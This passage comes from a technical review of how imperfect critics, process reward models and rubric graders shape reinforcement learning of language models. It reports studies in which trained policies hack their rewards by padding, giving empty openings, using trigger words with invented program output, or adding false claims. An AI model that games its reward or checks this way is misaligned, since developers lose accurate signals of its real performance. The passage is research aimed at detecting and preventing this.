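where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for π\* into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any policy π,

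average reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* achieves the maximum.

When the critic only passes or fails a trace, this formula describes a soft gate. A failing trace keeps e^(−1/β) of its original weight relative to a passing one, which is 14% at β = 0.5 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. *GIST* (2026) uses this factor directly as a loss weight. As β approaches zero, failing traces disappear and passing ones keep their original proportions, as they would under an ordinary gate. The KL divergence also approaches the gate's value, log(1/*a*), where *a* is the share of traces that pass before training.

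The same β is stricter on easy problems than on hard ones. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of traces to pass after training, β must be 0.45 if half passed before, but 0.23 if only a tenth did.

With graded scores, a small β can be dangerous. For example, the rare exploit from earlier is a wrong trace that appears once in 1,000 attempts and scores 1.0. Correct traces make up 30% of attempts and score 0.9, and ordinary wrong traces score 0.1.

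| β | Correct | Exploit | Ordinary wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 0.2% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

A pass-or-fail critic cannot cause this reversal at the optimum, because traces with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other. If a fifth of the passing traces on a problem are wrong before training, a fifth are still wrong at the optimum.

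### Why real training misses this target

Language models share parameters across problems, and training changes those parameters in small steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calculates the effect exactly in a setting small enough to allow it, where a tiny transformer chose among 100 possible answers to each of 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

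When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16%, with a wide margin of error. With three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

The baseline explains the fall. When the checker rejects an answer on one problem, the answer scores below the baseline there and gets a negative advantage. The update makes that answer less likely on that problem and, because the parameters are shared, on other problems too. An answer that the checker accepts on every problem isn't made less likely in this way. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference between narrow and universal errors disappeared. They planted the wrong answers during earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would find such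 errors by itself.

Training can also lose variety that the optimum would preserve. A language model can easily learn to repeat one accepted trace, but reproducing all accepted traces in their original proportions is much harder. Dymetman shows this with three-symbol sequences, which pass if their first and last symbols match. The policy could condition each symbol only on the previous one, so it could not represent the filtered distribution. With 1/β = 10, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, although nine sequences passed. Other policies with the same restriction came much closer to the filtered distribution.

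*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes this loss of variety to the divergence that training minimises, not to the filtered target. Minimising that divergence favours concentrating on a few high-scoring regions. The paper's method uses other divergences, some of which preserve much more variety but reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Scores relative to a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn scores into advantages. The policy writes several traces for one problem, and each trace's advantage is

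(score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In the cookie problem, for example, traces A and B are correct and traces C and E are not. The critic scores of these four traces have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.24.

| Trace | Answer | Critic's score | Advantage from critic | Advantage from answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 (right) | 0.92 | +0.67 | +1 |
| B | 6 (right) | 0.81 | +0.22 | +1 |
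| C | 4.5 (wrong) | 0.35 | −1.69 | −1 |
| E | 3 (wrong) | 0.95 | +0.80 | −1 |

Trace E again gets the largest push. B, although correct, gets only a small one, because its score is close to the group mean.

If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. With an answer key, this happens when every trace is right or every trace is wrong. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, so a critic that overrates every trace on a problem equally does no harm here.

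A learned critic rarely gives exactly equal scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Suppose three traces score 0.90 and one scores 0.91. The advantages are −0.58 for the three and +1.73 for the other, the same as if an answer key had marked one trace right and three wrong. When every trace is wrong, an exact check therefore leaves the policy alone, while a learned critic can still push it hard toward whichever wrong trace looks slightly better. (Some variants of GRPO skip the division for reasons of this kind.)

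### High scores without correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues ran GRPO with a process critic's scores as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step. In the other, it was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error.

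With the Skywork critic, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen critic, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

To find out what the Skywork critic was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The critic's average score for the policy's solutions had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, to style. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork critic's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop seems to come from what the policy learned in training.

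The other 57% remained after rewording. Since the policy still solved almost nothing, much of this part probably reflects content that looked more mathematical or more complete, rather than better reasoning.

By the end of the Qwen run, the policy responded to every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the response's lowest step score was perfect.

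This was a severe test because the problems were far too hard for the policy. Almost every group contained only wrong traces, so an answer key would usually have given no training signal. The critics still ranked the traces, and the policy learned from that ranking. On problems the policy could sometimes solve, the critics might have taught it something useful before they failed.

### Combining step scores

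A developer who trains with a process critic has to decide how to combine its step scores. Math-Shepherd, according to Zheng and colleagues, used each step's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The standard method then credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, often discounted. The table shows how different rules rank four invented traces.

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Last | Minimum | Product |
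| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Wrong step, confident ending | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wrong step, much padding | nine of 0.8, one of 0.1 | 7.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing positive step scores rewards longer reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that it also lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the critic's errors accumulate in the sum.

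Using the last score works if it reflects the whole trace, but otherwise it rewards a confident ending. The minimum and the product penalize a wrong step however much good material surrounds it. Neither distinguishes a sound solution from a refusal to attempt one, because avoiding risky steps also avoids low scores. In this example, the opening sentence alone scores highest under every rule except the sum, which favors the padded trace.

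### Giving credit to the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blamed much of the trouble on adding up step scores. They noticed that systems choosing among finished traces often rank them by their lowest step score, while reinforcement learning uses the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps receive no credit. In practice, they multiply each step's reward by a weight close to 1 for the lowest-scoring step and close to 0 for the rest, then run the usual summing code.

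In one example from training, a policy planned its approach in three steps and then made errors in a six-step solution. Summing the critic's step scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. Repeated over many problems, this taught the policy to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

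Cheng and colleagues trained policies on about 8,000 competition problems with a critic built from human labels of reasoning steps. With summed credit, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimum credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the policy reached 49.3%. Training with an answer key alone reached 48.3%.

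The minimum delayed the failure but did not prevent it. At step 270, the critic's score kept rising while correctness fell sharply. Every run that relied on the critic alone eventually failed this way. The policy learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The critic scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow, so it treated these outputs as harmless first steps.

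Adding an answer key for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that improvement comes from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems. The average on the other four benchmarks hardly changed. The mixed reward also did best with two other starting models, by two to three points, so it probably helps somewhat.

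In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average step reward once for every remaining step. The total subtracted then depended on the number of steps in the trace, which broke the rule that a baseline must be independent of the trace. The policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later reused the PURE method with different critics. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a critic that needed no human labels scored 4 points higher on average than one trained with an answer key. But two 7-billion-parameter policies trained with a supervised critic exploited the reward so quickly that the researchers could not evaluate them.

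### Tying each step to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, changed what the critic predicts. Their method is called Conditional Reward Modeling. For each step *t*, the critic estimates *h*(*t*), the probability that the reasoning goes irretrievably wrong at that step, given that it was still on track before. The probability that the whole trace succeeds is then the product of the values 1 − *h*(*t*), and the reward for each step is

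*r*(*t*) = log(1 − *h*(*t*)).

Suppose a trace has three steps with values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 for 1 − *h*. Its chance of success is their product, 0.43. The step rewards are the logarithms of these values: −0.05, −0.11 and −0.69. Summing them is now appropriate because the total, −0.85, is the logarithm of the trace's chance of success. No reward is above zero, so a later good step cannot cancel an earlier bad one, and padding cannot raise the total.

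The critic learns from reasoning traces labelled with whether the final answer was right and, if not, where the reasoning first failed. Zhang and colleagues used the critic to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and tested the trained model on six sets of competition and benchmark problems.

| Reward used in training | Average over six sets | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary process critic | 36.9% | 10.0% |
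| PURE, critic only | 42.2% | 26.6% |
| Conditional critic only | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| Answer key only | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| Conditional critic and answer key | 49.7% | 33.3% |

With the ordinary critic, the score climbed while accuracy fell and the policy filled its traces with repeated text. The conditional critic showed no such breakdown during the reported training. Its lead over PURE on AIME 2024, 43.3% to 26.6%, is a difference of only five problems out of 30. Without AIME 2024, its average is still about four points above PURE's.

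Zhang and colleagues derive their step rewards from a reward-shaping theorem, under which adding progress rewards of a certain form does not change which policies are best. The theorem does not protect against errors in the critic. In the runs without an answer key, the policy still maximised the critic's estimate of success, and a trace with no substance could score perfectly if the critic failed to detect that it never gives an answer. The better results may come from a critic with fewer exploitable mistakes, rather than from a reward that a policy cannot exploit.

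### A near-perfect probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe to test whether high accuracy is enough to make a critic safe to use as a reward. Their Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used a model with half a billion parameters and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check any answer exactly.

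The probe read the policy's activations at the end of each reasoning trace. It scored a random correct trace above a random wrong one 98% of the time. Using it to pick the best of 16 traces raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

They then used the probe's score as the reward for 100 training steps. One run started from a policy already trained with the exact check, and the other from a policy that had only imitated example solutions. The last column counts only the first answer, because the policy sometimes gave several.

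| Starting policy | Probe's score | Exact checker's score | First-answer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with exact check | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Trained on examples only | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

In the first run, the two scores stayed close for about 30 steps and then diverged. In the second run, the policy's traces differed from the probe's training traces, and the scores diverged almost immediately.

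The probe had learned from traces in which correct answers tended to come with orderly, confident writing. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of this style, such as "step by step" and "this works". In the policy trained with the exact check, 15% of traces had at least three signs, and the number of signs correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second run, every trace had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one trace, the policy had to reach 25 but confidently gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

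Yeung and Ramaswamy then looked for safer ways to use the same probe:

- **Multiplying by the exact check.** The reward was the probe's score times the checker's score. A readable but wrong answer gets 0.1 from the checker, so no wrong trace could earn more than 0.1. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when the checker's score was the whole reward.
- **Selecting traces.** The policy wrote eight traces per problem, and only the four that the probe scored highest affected the update. The exact check still supplied their rewards. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, and the policy gave about half as many answers per trace.
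- **Using the probe as a baseline.** The advantage of trace *i* would be its exact-check reward minus the average probe score of the other traces in its group. That average does not depend on trace *i*, so the earlier proof applies and the probe cannot change the average update. They wrote the code for this design but did not run the comparison.

Neither accuracy gain was statistically significant in the more cautious analysis, so the first two designs look safe but not clearly better than the exact check alone.

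Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less directly it influences the gradient. But every safe design also kept the exact check in the reward, and the runs that failed left it out, so the experiment cannot show whether the probe's indirect influence or the exact check made those designs safe. None of the three designs works as described on tasks without an exact check, which is where Yeung and Ramaswamy expect developers to be most tempted to reward a probe's score.

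### Rubrics as rewards

For tasks without an exact check, developers can use a rubric grader's verdicts as the reward, with a weight for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data company Scale AI, describe the usual reward as

(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable ones avoided) / total weight.

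Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for naming two side effects and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that names only one side effect but meets the other two criteria should get 0.7. An inaccurate critic may give it 1.0. If the answer also recommends a dangerous dose, even a critic that applies the rubric perfectly gives it 0.7, because no criterion mentions the dose.

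Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two kinds of failure separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in training, graded the results with the same rubrics.

The test for misapplied criteria covered those that the critic had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. It measured what share of these, by weight, all three outside judges rejected. With the weak critic, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong critic, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. These figures are probably too low, because a criterion counted as misapplied only if all three judges rejected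 it.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The critics accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. The weak critic made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

On a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong critic was still improving when training ended.

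The strong critic did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The outside judges preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

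The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could go wrong. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding claims, and during training its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

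Other researchers have begun to study the two failures under more controlled conditions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives the critic a known bias, so that researchers can watch a policy learn to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to score well with a fixed template. But this can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so training would still not penalize the dangerous dose in the example.

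## Which errors of a critic do damage

A policy can learn to trigger a critic's errors when they follow a pattern, but it cannot exploit random errors. Some of the critics described above made patterned errors and ruined a policy within a hundred training steps. In other experiments, researchers deliberately gave the wrong reward on a random 40% of problems, and the policy still learned almost as much as it did with perfect rewards.

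### Policies that learn from wrong rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an answer key. They swapped the rewards on a random share of the problems, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. Accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with no swaps, and still reached 72.02% with 40% of the problems swapped. Training collapsed at 50%, where the reward carries no information.

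Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks and rewarded each program for the share of its three unit tests that it passed. They added noise by reversing, with a set probability, every test result for every program in a group. The average score on 90 held-out tasks was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of this baseline with up to 20% noise, was about two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The study is small, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues warn that their results do not establish a general threshold.

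The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, from A to −A. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)A − *p*A = (1 − 2*p*)A.

At 20% noise, the average update has 60% of its normal size and still points the right way. At 50% it vanishes.

Lv and colleagues offer another explanation, that traces with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the policy kept revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of space. So a reward that doesn't depend on the answer can bring out abilities the policy already has, at least for a while. But the averaging argument is enough to explain why swapped rewards do so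 little harm.

### A condition for learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended the averaging argument to critics whose true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F can take any values. They assume that the critic's verdict depends only on chance and on whether the trace is correct. The average reward is then T for a correct trace and F for a wrong one. After GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of a correct trace exceeds that of a wrong one by

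J/σ, where J = T − F.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. If *p* is the share of wrong traces and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the model gives

d*p*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Every factor except J is positive, so wrong traces die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Errors that leave J positive slow training but do not change its end result.

A critic can meet this condition despite making many errors. The leaky critic from the first worked example, with T = 90% and F = 50%, has a J of 0.4. It did badly as a gate, but using it as a reward should still improve the policy, because it is more likely to accept a correct trace than a wrong one.

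Rad and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, adding random errors to the test results. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
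| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended after two passes through the data, so the claim that they would eventually catch up rests on the theory.

The weak point is the assumption that the critic treats all wrong traces alike. In the earlier example of a hundred filtering rounds, J starts at 0.79, which looks safe, but falls to −0.05 as plausible errors become the most common kind. Rad and colleagues' equations allow T and F to change during training, but their experiments held both fixed.

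An average can also hide which tasks the errors occur on. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the natural mistakes of weak test suites, for which J was well above zero. As the theory predicts, the share of reward going to false positives did not grow during training. Even so, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a static check could identify in advance.

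### What the tolerance depends on

Errors that differ between traces in the same group seem to do more harm than errors the whole group shares. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' policy reached a best score of about 0.89 when errors affected every program in a group alike and 0.85–0.86 when they affected programs separately, compared with 0.90 without noise. Separate errors can change which program in the group looks best. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that separate errors would only slow training, so they swapped rewards for whole problems. Some of Plesner and colleagues' settings had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

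How well training tolerates noise also depends on the policy. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at mathematics, tolerated noise poorly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that random rewards sometimes improved models on tasks they already suited, but consistently failed to help on other tasks. Some of the reported tolerance may therefore reflect how little the policy had left to learn. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes the broader claim that this kind of training is robust to noisy data.

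Results with learned critics are mixed. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a critic with 75% accuracy trained almost as good a policy as one with 85%, while one with 65% did much worse. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. They tried critics with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, and both recognised more than 90% of the passing results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with the larger critic and 0.704 with the smaller one. With the smaller critic, the policy's score later fell to 0.652, even as the critic's scores rose. Plesner and colleagues could not have predicted this from their experiments with random noise, because they redrew the noise each time they gave the policy a task, whereas a learned critic tends to repeat its mistakes.

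### Errors that a policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors. Random errors depend only on chance and on whether the trace is correct, so their rates for correct and incorrect traces are fixed. The rates of systematic errors can change during training, as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, and the researchers could add any error they chose to its verdicts. They trained two models for 500 steps, generating new problems at every step. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

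| Planted error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
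| Accepts any trace containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any trace containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the ideal run but eventually comes close to it. In a plateau, it rises but levels off well below the ideal run, and in a collapse, it falls.

Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the critic rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models could then learn arithmetic.

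Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the critic accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every trace in a group then got the same reward, which left the policy with little to learn from. The policy was still roughly right, because an approximate answer takes most of the same work as an exact one.

### "Certainly" and "python"

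The two trigger words gave such different results because each came with its own style of answer. After opening with "Certainly", the policy worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the program's output, so the critic rewarded invented output when it rewarded the word. In one trace, the policy gave −33.0534 for a sum that equals 79.637.

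Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, it is

C(*t*) = the average of A\*(*y*) over all traces *y* that contain *t*,

where A\* is the advantage a trace would get from the exact check. Suppose two of four traces are right, with advantages of +1, and two are wrong, with −1. A phrase found in both right traces and one wrong trace has a conditional advantage of +0.33. If it appears in one right trace and both wrong ones, it has −0.33.

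They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Traces containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

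A critic that accepts every trace containing "to the result" starts with roughly the same error rate as one that accepts every trace containing "reason step by". But "to the result" appears in normal solutions, while the policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had as poor a conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was rarer, and training on the correct answers removed it before it could spread. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage still spread because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning.

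A critic with a lower initial error rate can still do more damage. In one experiment, the critic accepted approximate answers only if they were above the correct one, or only if they were below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the policy ended up less accurate, especially when the policy was OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

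The results were similar across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, the errors were artificial and the task was simple. A real critic may have several weaknesses that interact.

### Auditing a critic before training

If the error rate is a poor guide, developers need another measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes selection error, the probability that the critic prefers the worse of two traces of different quality, with a tie counted as half an error.

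They tested it on a task where a program can calculate the quality of an explanation exactly. Each request is described by ten features, such as the user's role and whether the request contains personal data, and a set of access rules allows or blocks it. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, has to explain the decision. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer do so if any feature is removed from the set.

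Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. Quality is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In one trace, the policy cited eight features, three of which mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its quality was 0.55.

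Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the exact score in seven ways and trained a policy against each version for 150 steps. Quality before training was 0.731. In the table, bias is the critic's average score minus true quality, so a positive value means the critic scores too high on average. Entries with two final values show two runs.

| Critic | Selection error | Bias | Final quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
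| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features guarantee the decision? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, with no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads whether each feature was cited, 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
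| The same, 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules, with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

An audit of this kind needs no policy. The researchers wrote explanations from templates, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature, and checked which ones each critic preferred. (The values in the table come from a second audit, after these training runs. The audit before training gave almost the same selection error for the sufficiency critic, 0.208.)

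Citing more features can never make the decision less certain, so the policy learned to raise the sufficiency critic's score by citing unnecessary ones. In the first run, the critic's score on 96 held-out cases reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations did not get longer, so monitoring length would not have caught the padding. The recall-only critic encouraged the same padding, and its score reached 0.974 when true quality was 0.692.

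The outcome-only critic failed differently, giving no training signal on 137 of the 150 steps because the policy nearly always stated the right decision. Random misreading spread its damage over every step. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of traces. Random misreading did far more harm with an earlier training method that did not limit the size of updates. Quality then fell to 0.083, though that figure comes from a test of only eight cases.

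The critics that ranked explanations mostly correctly did little harm. The critic with outdated rules often gave scores that were far too low, but the policy improved about as much as with the exact score. The critic that confused related features was harmless in one run and slightly harmful in the other.

The language-model judge also did no measurable harm. Final quality was 0.865, against an average of 0.871 with the exact score. The judge's scores for the untrained policy averaged 0.884, well above the true 0.731, but it rarely preferred the worse explanation in the audit. This suggested that the policy would not exploit the judge, as the researchers had informally expected it to. This was a single run, and the judge only identified the cited features while an exact formula did the rest, so the result is little evidence about a judge that scores whole solutions.

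### How well selection error predicts damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final quality with the exact score, 0.871, minus the final quality with the degraded critic. They fitted the relation

damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*,

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which the traces in a group received different scores. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic critics and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, *s* was 0.209 and *u* was 0.547. The formula gives a damage of 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only critic it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.16.

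An optimistic critic was about 2.3 times as harmful as a pessimistic one when the same amount of selection error reached the policy, probably because it gives high scores for something the policy can easily do, such as padding. A pessimistic critic wastes good traces by scoring them too low, but it gives the policy fewer easy ways to raise its score.

The researchers repeated the experiment with new software, a second model and several training settings. The sufficiency critic again did more damage than the one with outdated rules in every configuration tested. β was again higher for optimistic critics, but its two values fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The ratio between them was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Damage from the sufficiency critic ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

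Developers can therefore use an audit to tell which of two critics is riskier, but they cannot yet use it to predict how much quality a policy will lose. An audit also covers only the kinds of trace that the developer thought to include. Without the padded explanations, the sufficiency critic would have looked much safer.

### More accurate critics that did worse in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch in mathematics, where a checker compares the policy's answer with an answer key. Over 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average, for example because "180 minutes" didn't match "3 hours". This happened more often with stronger policies, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

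The researchers therefore added a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. Policies trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when an off-the-shelf model rechecked the rejections.

Next they fine-tuned a model to check answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision was 0.73, up from 0.68 for the off-the-shelf model, and its recall was 0.62, up from 0.49. In training, however, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that this critic accepted, and average accuracy peaked at only 55.6%. The fixed set contained answers from models that had not been trained against this critic. Critics that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning were harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no sign of hacking.

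### Reconciling the two sides

The policy has nothing to exploit in random errors, so they mostly average out as long as J is positive. A systematic error does serious damage when the policy can reach it, gets enough reward for it, and becomes less correct by pursuing it. Variations on the "python" experiment show that all three conditions matter.

The critic would have accepted any trace containing the word "python", but an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose as it did with the exact check. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* applies the same idea to mistakes in an answer key. If the key to the cookie problem wrongly gives 17 and the policy never answers 17, every trace scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the mistake. But the policy does sometimes answer 3, so it can learn that wrong answer if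 the key gives it.

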